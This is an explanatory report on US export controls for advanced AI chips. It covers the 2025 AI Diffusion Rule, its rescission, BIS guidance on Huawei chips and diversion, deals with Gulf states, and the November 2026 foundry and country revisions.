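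Kessler's answer doesn't fully address Warren's point. A foundry commits an offence by selling to a front company if it knows, or ought to know, what its customer is. BIS wrote the presumption for foundries that have been fooled, and in that case the safeguard is the license requirement. So from May 2025 to November 2026 the safeguard seems to have depended mostly on foundries choosing to be careful. Moolenaar, who otherwise welcomed the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, warned that companies could later use the ambiguity as an excuse, and asked BIS whether it had found any diversion as a result.

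### The November 2026 revision

Under the rule of 19 November 2026, better known for its controls on remote access, foundries and packagers now need a license, whatever the destination, for a 3A090.a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized (National Law Review, 2026). This requirement is a separate provision of the regulations and no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS also no longer lets designers use the transistor-count option if they are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, one of the country groups covered by the October 2023 license requirements, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The worry, as Lee Hyung-doo (2026) explains in the South Korean newspaper *ETNews*, is that a Chinese investor could set up a company in Southeast Asia, split an AI chip into pieces that each stay under the limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry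 make them.

The table applies both versions of the rule to a 7-nanometre chip whose finished package has 20 billion transistors.

| Designer | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Approved | Approved |
| Small Dutch company | Authorized, or passes on the count | Authorized, or passes on the count |
| Malaysian company | Passes on the count | Needs approval, or the foundry needs a license |
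| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Passes on the count | Foundry needs a license |
| Company in Shanghai | Passes on the count | Foundry needs a license |

Together, the two rules seem to leave a Chinese designer no way to avoid the license requirement for any logic chip made on these processes. That would include phone processors, so the requirement would extend well beyond the AI chips BIS set out to control.

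Companies from friendly countries also lose out. Israeli designers can't be authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. Lee reports that most designers who relied on the transistor count were small and lacked approval, and that South Korea's chip industry expects to lose business. Samsung and five other Korean companies are among the 24 approved packagers.

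After 31 December 2026, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extra months before this deadline to lead to about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

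## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have done?

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released on 13 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, would have extended the chip controls from 44 countries and Macau to the whole world. A seller would have needed a license or an exception to send a top AI chip anywhere. The rule would also have capped the computing power that most countries could buy and, for the first time, restricted exports of trained AI models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls it perhaps "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history".

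Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Sellers therefore never had to work within its limits. The text stayed in the regulations, and in August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online copy, still included the exception for close partners under *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

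### Which sales needed a license

The worldwide license requirement covered the chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, and servers containing them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, left the weaker chips in 3A090.b under the country list of October 2023. BIS also extended the Advanced Computing Authorized exception to every country outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau, so a shop in Brazil could have gone on importing fast gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 without applying for anything.

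BIS widened the foreign direct product rule, so a chip shipped to Warsaw from a Taiwanese factory would have needed the same license as one shipped from California.

To protect the supply chain, another exception let companies develop, produce or store controlled chips without needing a license to receive them, as long as they were outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau and weren't controlled by a foreign government. A server plant in Malaysia could therefore keep building H100s into servers, provided it recorded at least every six months what entered and left the site. It couldn't train AI models on the chips.

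BIS expected the rule to add about 800 submissions, half the 1,600 extra license applications it had forecast for the chip provisions of October 2022. Presumably it thought the rule's license exceptions would cover most of the trade.

The rule also changed the older controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, BIS moved the headquarters rule for the most powerful chips from its own section into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, the headquarters rule no longer had a clear legal basis.

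### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Terms for an H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close partners | 18 countries | No license if the buyer signs a certificate |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | License, with a presumption of denial, as before |
| Middle group | All other countries | License or exception, with limits on quantity |

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the United States and the 18 close partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

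Ten of the countries on the list belong to the European Union. The other 17 EU members were left off, including Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, as were Israel, India, Switzerland and Singapore. BIS gave two criteria, whether a partner's government had taken measures to prevent diversion and whether its companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the interests it shared with the United States. BIS published no country-by-country assessment, so outsiders couldn't tell which criterion Switzerland or Portugal had failed.

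A buyer in a partner country would have had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies headquartered or located outside the partner group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the largest models. Once a buyer's chips totaled 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller would have had to send the certificate to BIS.

The partner exception depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. A Polish company building a data center in Frankfurt could not have used it, but a German company building one there could have.

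### How buyers in the middle group could get chips

BIS wrote all its limits in TPP. An H100 scores 15,824, so dividing by that number gives the limit in H100s.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders | Any buyer | 26.9 million per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| National allocation | Buyers with a license | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
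| National trusted status | Data center companies BIS approves for one country | 633 million to 5,064 million per company per country | About 40,000 to 320,000 |
| Universal trusted status | Approved companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US or a partner country | 7 percent of the company's computing power per country | Depends on the company |

The rule would have let sellers fill small orders without a license, up to an annual limit for each buyer, once the buyer certified that it hadn't already used up its limit. Sellers would have had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the shipment and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). They would also have had to sell directly to the buyer, not through distributors. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group with five subsidiaries would have had one limit. But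 a smuggler with five unconnected front companies would have had five limits, and BIS would have had to spot this from the certificates.

**The national allocation.** For larger orders, BIS would have presumed approval until a country reached its allocation, then denied further applications. Each country would have had 790 million TPP for three years, regardless of population, so India would have had as much as Malta. Chips shipped before 2025 would not have counted against the allocation, and chips that broke or left the country would have stopped counting.

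Applicants would have had to attach a firm purchase order, and a license would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four. These conditions would have made it hard for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS also promised public updates on how much of each allocation remained.

A government that gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips could get its country's allocation raised by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100s. BIS created a list for countries that had done so, but it was empty in late January 2025.

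**National trusted status.** BIS had opened its validated end-user program to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two. A company with national status could receive chips in one named country without a license for each shipment, but needed separate approval for each additional country. The company's limit started at 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 and grew by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 in 2027.

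These are totals that a company could have installed at a given time, not new chips each quarter. Several approved companies could each have had that many in the same country, and their chips wouldn't have counted against the national allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary "company ABC", whose licensed chips count against its host country's allocation until it gets trusted status and its own limit.

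**Universal trusted status.** Only companies with their headquarters or their ultimate parent in the United States or a partner country could apply for this. One approval covered data centers everywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, but the company had to respect limits on where it put its computing power:

- at most 25 percent outside the United States and the partner countries;
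- at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group;
- for US companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have up to 500,000 abroad, including 250,000 in the middle group. The 7 percent limit would cap it at 70,000 in any one country in that group, such as India, so it would have to spread the 250,000 over at least four countries. The 70,000 chips in India would exceed India's national allocation but wouldn't count against it. A French company of the same size would face the 25 and 7 percent limits but wouldn't have to keep any of its chips in France.

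BIS said it would decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days "as appropriate", but it set no such target for national status. It also left unclear whether national status required an arrangement between the US government and the applicant's. One passage in the rule makes the arrangement a condition, but under another it only "may be sought".

### The conditions for trusted status

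Most of the security conditions applied to both kinds of trusted status. The data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security standard for commercial cloud services, and have an approved outside auditor confirm it every year. The server area could have no windows, and the data center needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. People who had worked for an arms-embargoed country's government, military or intelligence service, or for an organisation on the Entity List, needed an escort to enter. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the main security standards.

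Other conditions concerned the company's dealings with China:

- It could have no ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence organisations that US export rules restrict.
- It had to end any dependence on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed countries. In practice, this meant choosing Nvidia or AMD over Huawei.
- It had to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology companies, even if it wasn't American.
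- It had to report nearly all ownership stakes and loans from companies based in arms-embargoed countries.

The company had to report to BIS twice a year on the chips at each of its facilities. Applicants for national status also had to list their customers and explain how they would verify that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a chip takes to exchange a signal with a secure server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Relabelling a chip or hiding it in someone else's inventory would not make the signal arrive sooner.

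A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide.

### A company in Warsaw orders 20,000 H100s

Suppose a Polish cloud company wanted 20,000 H100s, or about 316 million TPP, for a data center in Warsaw. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, it could buy them without a license. With the rule in effect from May 2025, it would have had the following options.

Small orders would bring in 1,700 chips a year, so the purchase would take almost 12 years.

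With a license, the company could get all 20,000 chips at once, but they would take up 40 percent of Poland's three-year allocation. If other Polish buyers had already received licenses for 35,000, only 15,000 would be left and BIS would deny the other 5,000. The company would then need the Polish government to negotiate a higher allocation.

National trusted status would suit the company better. The limit in the second quarter of 2025 was 60,000 H100s, so the order would fit easily, and it would not count against Poland's allocation. In return, the company would have to rebuild its security to American standards, show BIS its customer list and remove any Huawei AI chips it relied on. Poland might also have to reach an arrangement with Washington first.

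The company could not get universal status, assuming that its ultimate parent is also Polish. It could still rent the computing power from an American cloud company with universal status. Under the 7 percent limit, the cloud company would have to own at least 286,000 H100s in total to put 20,000 in Poland. Only the largest cloud companies operate on that scale, so they would have had a clear advantage in countries like Poland.

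None of these routes would have let the company train a frontier model in Warsaw. Without BIS's permission, companies with trusted status couldn't train the models described below in middle-group countries or for customers based there. These companies could run such models for customers, and could adapt one with extra training of up to 25 percent of the original amount.

### The control on model weights

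A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's permission and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Exporting them to any country would have required a license.

The rule includes a formula for estimating the operations in a simple network layer:

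operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. For each piece, the computer performs about 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. As a rough guide for a whole language model, the formula implies that one with 1 trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion words or word fragments.

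A developer couldn't stay under the threshold by training one large model on the output of another. If more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the output of a model with unpublished weights that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would count as at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and would need a license.

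BIS exempted open-weight models, meaning those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now, and knew of none that had passed 10²⁶ operations. Developers could also modify an open model with up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ further operations, or 25 percent of its training, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the binding text has the larger figure.)

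Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, since there would be little reason to steal them. To apply this exemption, BIS would estimate how many training operations it takes to match the best open model using published methods. BIS specified that better methods should not lower this estimate. The effective threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, but never fall below 10²⁶ operations.

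For models over the threshold, the country groups came back in:

- A company based in the United States or a partner country could receive the weights without a license and store them anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, if the facility met the main security standards.
- For a company based elsewhere, BIS would presume denial.

The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A Brazilian developer that trained a covered model on H100s in São Paulo would have needed a US license to copy the weights to its own servers in Chile, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial.

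One security condition dealt with the theft of model weights through ordinary connections. If an interface's permitted speed would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the company had to limit that interface to a few well-defined functions. For 1 terabyte of weights, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

BIS put no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a company in Warsaw could have kept sending questions to an American chatbot and building products on the answers.

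### Why BIS wanted these limits

BIS argued that advanced models could help people with little expertise build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and strengthen foreign militaries. It wanted the largest chip clusters, and the models trained on them, to stay in places with a low risk of theft or misuse. But it accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad and that other countries should get the economic benefits of AI. This is why universal status allowed US companies to put up to half of their computing power abroad.

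If H100s average 40 percent of their top speed during training, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. That is nearly five years for a small-order buyer with 1,700 chips, five months with 20,000 chips, and two months with the 50,000 of a whole national allocation. The small-order limit would have kept a buyer far from the 10²⁶-operation threshold, but the national allocation would not have if a single company got most of it.

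BIS relied on leading developers to keep multiplying the scale of their training. It set the limits for national status about 12 months behind the clusters it thought they would need. This approach required BIS to forecast the size of those clusters three years ahead, and it gave no allocations beyond 2027.

The second aim was to stop diversion, and BIS again pointed to the chips that Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries. When it added countries to the list in 2023, smugglers could move to others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States put controls on Central Asia and the Middle East. A worldwide requirement would have left smugglers no uncontrolled country. It would also have given BIS a record of where large numbers of chips went, which it had lacked for most of the world.

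That record would have depended on honest paperwork, at least for small orders. A license application also can't show what happens to a chip after delivery, so BIS would still have needed inspectors or a technical way to locate chips. The reporting duties for trusted companies came closest to meeting that need.

Finally, BIS used access to chips as a bargaining tool. It wrote that the national allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for trusted status. A company that wanted more than its share of a 50,000-chip national allocation had a reason to accept American audits and give up Chinese equipment, and its government had a reason to offer assurances. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the whole AI market. This bargaining power was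 greatest while buyers had no good alternative to American chips.

BIS also hoped that if each generation of models spread in stages, researchers would have time to study its risks and develop protections before the weights and the largest clusters reached more countries. But BIS exempted open-weight models, so the delay could last only until someone published the weights of an equally capable model.

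## Why was the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded?

When the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, officials said it would have burdened American companies and offended friendly governments. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had made the same arguments for months, and Oracle had started before BIS released the text. They also warned that buyers who couldn't get American chips would buy Chinese ones. Most of the rule's defenders conceded that it had faults but wanted BIS to amend it instead.

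### Friends in the middle group

On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission objected in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that splitting the EU between the close partners and the middle group undermined the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). For example, a German company that had signed the partner certificate couldn't have resold its H100s to a Polish company without BIS's permission. India and Israel also complained about being left out of the partner group.

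Supporters hardly defended the list. *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a podcast recorded two days after the rule's release, discussed why even some NATO members were in the middle group. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said a country's placement depended partly on its own export controls, but he couldn't speak to how officials had chosen.

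The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended keeping the rule's three groups of countries and moving Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU into the top one. The AI developer Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) proposed letting countries move up by signing agreements against smuggling. The objection about allies was a good reason to add countries to the top group, but a weak reason to abolish the rule.

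### Would buyers have turned to China?

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, made this argument first, predicting in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. In January 2025 he added that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US companies by 80 percent. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published rule, which set no cap on sales within the United States or to buyers based in the 18 partner countries.

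Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that customers in the middle group needed to be confident of getting more computing power later, and would look elsewhere if they weren't. He called the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and compared the danger to China's rise in 5G phone networks.

Heim replied that China had very little to sell. To replace American suppliers, it would have to export hundreds of thousands of chips or more, and he put Huawei's best chip on the market, the Ascend 910B, at least four years behind Nvidia's. He had also checked the research group Epoch AI's database of about 800 AI models. Of the roughly 250 whose hardware was listed, only two used Huawei chips. A colleague who searched worldwide for data centers using Chinese AI chips found few.

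This evidence is limited. The database doesn't list the hardware for most of its models, and a count of models reveals little about chips used only to run finished models. But the opponents' claim was also testable, and neither Glueck nor Smith named a buyer that had switched.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, doubted that countries would pay for independence from American chips. She pointed out that the United States and its partners had spent eight or nine years discussing their reliance on China for critical minerals without diversifying much. But she expected the loss of trust to hurt other American technology exports.

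An apparent example came from Malaysia on 19 May 2025, six days after the rescission, when a deputy minister said that a national AI program would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The next day, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared reports of the speech to justify the repeal. But the minister's office retracted the remarks, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*).

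Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, later gave an estimate that supports Heim. He said Huawei would make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner op-ed *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*. China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before, so Huawei was far from meeting demand at home. But the shortage may not last. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judged that China's chipmaking machines would almost certainly be capable of printing millions of high-end dies in 2026. The Diffusion Rule's allocations ran until the end of 2027, so its supporters' best argument might have weakened while the limits still applied.

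### Could BIS have run it?

Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" drafted in secret. It also complained about controls on technology found in gaming PCs, although BIS had extended the license exception for fast gaming cards to nearly every country.

Eight days before BIS released the rule, Glueck (2025) criticized a draft of it in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He objected that BIS had not consulted the industry and that trusted status depended on FedRAMP High, a standard the US government wrote for its own sensitive data. Most commercial data centers don't meet it. BIS took comments only after issuing the rule.

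Smith disagreed with Glueck about security. Smith wanted BIS to keep the security standards for data centers but drop the country tiers and caps.

The rule's defenders compared it with the system it would have replaced. Since October 2023, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a license for each shipment, and officials could attach unpublished conditions. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Egan praised BIS for publishing its terms, and Heim noted that approved companies would no longer have to apply for each shipment. The Carnegie Endowment warned that dealing with every country separately would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of license decisions, and that the government lacked the staff to handle them.

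It was also unclear whether BIS had enough staff to carry out the rule. Microsoft and Anthropic, on opposite sides of the debate, both asked the government to give the agency more resources.

### How many buyers would have reached a limit?

Supporters of the rule said its caps would constrain very few countries. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 chips, so a national allocation would cover much of the commercial use in most countries. But it expected India to reach its cap quickly and recommended a higher one.

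Smith's example suggests that the limits were loose, at least for Microsoft. He had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland, whose leaders, he wrote, were asking why they were in the second tier. Anthropic puts the price of 1,700 H100s at roughly $40 million. At that price, $700 million would buy about 30,000, well within Poland's allocation of 50,000, even if Microsoft spent nothing on buildings or power. If Microsoft had won universal trusted status, its chips wouldn't have counted against the allocation. But Smith's point about confidence doesn't depend on anyone reaching the cap, because a customer planning for 2030 couldn't know what BIS would allow after 2027.

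The limits mattered most for very large projects, and Anthropic wanted them to restrict those projects. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build at full speed both in the United States and abroad, and that without the limits, foreign subsidies would draw the largest data centers overseas. The Carnegie Endowment had the same worry about the Gulf states. Nobody could test either side's forecast, because no buyer ever had to work within the limits.

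### Did smuggling justify a worldwide rule?

Glueck called the fears about diversion "unfounded". He wrote that cloud companies watch their chips closely because they earn money from them, and that a data center large enough to train a frontier model uses too much power to hide. This is a reasonable defence of American cloud companies, but smugglers mostly don't need them. They can set up a small company in a country where no license is required, order servers and ship them on.

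Anthropic based its case on such shell companies and cited a Singaporean prosecution over an alleged $390 million fraud involving servers. Some of its other examples are weaker. The 53,000 chips that it says a South Korean company sent to China were worth $12 million, or about $230 each, roughly 1% of the price of an H100. The processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump were Intel chips for ordinary computers.

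Anthropic also thought the rule left a gap that let buyers collect chips through several front companies. It wanted BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 chips that each buyer could get without a license. The Carnegie Endowment had the same concern and suggested a limit of about 300 that would double each year for three years.

The administration came to accept much of this argument. On the day it dropped the rule, BIS published a list of warning signs drawn from diversion schemes it had identified. By November 2026 it was requiring licenses for Malaysia as well.

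### What BIS did on 13 May 2025

In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements" and would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a strategy of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries". The release did not include the argument that buyers would have turned to China, which Sacks made publicly a week later, using the Malaysian speech.

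Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later, but gave no dates. The formal withdrawal took another 18 months. Until then, companies relied on an instruction that Kessler could have reversed, which led to the doubts about the foundry and headquarters rules. For sales of H100s, exporters went back to the October 2023 country list.

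Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and he and his hosts announced plans for large AI data centers there. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* noted that the rule would have set limits on countries he was visiting. Those countries were also among the buyers most likely to want more chips than a national allocation would allow. The rescission may have been timed to clear the way for those deals, but the 15 May deadline would have forced a decision that week anyway. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned that separate deals with governments could fragment the controls and make diversion easier.

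The European Commission welcomed the rescission. BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, telling companies which transactions it would examine. According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*, these documents are not official rules.

### Using Huawei's chips

The most contentious document was BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 is an old provision of the export regulations. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, service or use an item covered by US rules if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, those rules in connection with it. BIS applied it to Chinese AI chips in four steps:

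1. Chinese companies probably design their chips with American software, or have them made on equipment derived from American technology. The foreign direct product rule therefore covers the chips, even those made in China.
2. If a chip is powerful enough for entry 3A090, someone probably needed a license to send the design to the factory and another to send the chip back. The involvement of Huawei, or of certain other companies on the Entity List, would also have required one.
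3. Unless BIS granted those licenses, whoever made the chip probably broke the rules.
4. Anyone who knows this and uses the chip may therefore be breaking them too.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but the presumption covers any 3A090 chip from a company based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. So a Brazilian hospital that ran its software on Ascend 910Cs could face US penalties even if it never dealt with an American. BIS advised buyers to ask the supplier to confirm that the licenses existed. It exempted people who obtain a chip only to analyse it, for example by taking it apart. The TSMC dies that TechInsights had found in the 910B made the presumption more plausible for that chip than for one made entirely in China.

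Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concluded that the guidance effectively banned both Americans and foreigners from using these chips. The usual license exceptions don't lift the ban because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

The Commerce Department went further than the legal argument in its first announcement, claiming that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates US export controls", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *China Slams US Over 'Bullying' on AI Chips in Sign of Discord* (2025). Within days BIS replaced this with a reference to "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese chips. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the new press release on 16 May. The guidance itself still contained the list of chips, the presumption and the threat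 of fines and imprisonment, so the new wording made little legal difference.

China's commerce ministry called the announcement "unilateral bullying" on 15 May, days after China and the United States agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs. On 19 May a spokesperson said that the wording had changed but the substance had not, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025). The ministry objected in particular to the United States interfering with how Chinese companies use Chinese chips inside China.

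Two days later, China warned that anyone who implemented the US measures, or helped to, could be breaking Chinese law, including its law against foreign sanctions, according to Asia News Network's *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (2025). A multinational company with offices in Shanghai could thus risk US penalties for using Ascend chips there and Chinese penalties for refusing to.

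### Training models for Chinese companies

In a separate policy statement, BIS (2025) dealt with cloud companies that train AI models for customers based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. It listed three activities that might need a license:

- selling AI chips to a cloud company that will use them for such training;
- switching chips that a cloud company already has to such training;
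- for Americans, supporting the training in any way, including under an ordinary service contract.

Under the policy statement, each activity needed a license only if the company or person involved knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so most of the business needed none. If a Singaporean cloud company rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese start-up that was training a shopping assistant, for example, neither the cloud company nor its chip supplier needed a license. The press release had warned about both training and running Chinese models, but the policy statement covered only training.

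BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. The Singaporean company would therefore have had to worry about how its customer's model might later be used.

### Warning signs of diversion

The third document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 warning signs for sellers. Some concern the buyer's history and address:

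- It bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or its purchases rose sharply afterwards.
- It has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
- It gives a home address for an order too large for personal use, or its address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- It won't say where its headquarters or its parent company's headquarters is.

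Other warning signs concern the chips' destination. A seller should be suspicious if a data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers, or if a cloud company can't confirm that its users are not based in China.

BIS recommended that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. It also recommended that they get written confirmation from the data center and, ideally, visit it or send an independent auditor. BIS advised extra scrutiny for data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run around 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips.

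The first warning sign is too broad to be very useful by itself. Most companies that wanted AI chips in 2025 had bought none before October 2022, because the rush for them only started after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The power question is harder for a smuggler to get around, because a rented office can't supply enough power for 100 servers and an auditor can see that in a few minutes.

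For most sales outside the listed countries, these checks replaced the licenses and certificates that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. The checks were voluntary, and a seller who skipped them faced no consequences unless the chips turned up in China and investigators traced them back. A seller who had seen several of the warning signs and shipped anyway would then struggle to claim ignorance, because US export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

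## How has the US controlled chips in third countries since the rescission?

After BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, it took 18 months to write a replacement. In the meantime, sellers followed the October 2023 country list, so they needed a license for most Gulf states but not for India or Malaysia, as Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. The administration negotiated separately with a few governments that wanted large numbers of chips. Chinese companies rented chips in countries where non-Chinese buyers could install them without a license, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict the practice.

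### Deals with individual governments

The first deals came out of Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help run it. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centers there. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 chips.

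The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both on the October 2023 list, so advanced AI chips could not be exported to them without BIS approval. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised both G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 scores at least 40,000 TPP, so 35,000 of them total at least 1.4 billion TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each country 790 million TPP over three years, although a company with trusted status could have bought more.

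In July 2026, BIS published a separate rule for the Emirates, "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". BIS now presumes it will approve license applications for AI chips going there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Sellers need no license if the final recipient and every user are on a list of approved entities, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

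The administration also wanted to sell more American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government would support the chosen packages with financing and diplomacy. The packages still had to comply with export controls, including license requirements.

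The same month, press reports described a draft rule that would have required licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS didn't issue the rule, but 16 months later put both countries on its new list.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the headquarters rule still applied worldwide, after some sellers had thought it lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Crowell & Moring, the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule affected only licenses based on destination. BIS added that legitimate data center operators didn't have to stop using the chips they already had, "until further notice". A Chinese-owned company that had bought chips during the year when the headquarters rule was in doubt could therefore apparently keep running them.

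### How Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia

Before November 2026, a company in Beijing could rent H100s in Malaysia from a Malaysian or Singaporean cloud company with no Chinese parent, send its training data there, and download the trained model's weights. Under BIS's guidance at the time, none of this needed a license unless the companies knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

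Companies as large as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could rent in this way, and according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* the data centers that served them broke no law. (BIS now disputes this for data centers where a Chinese tenant used most of the chips.)

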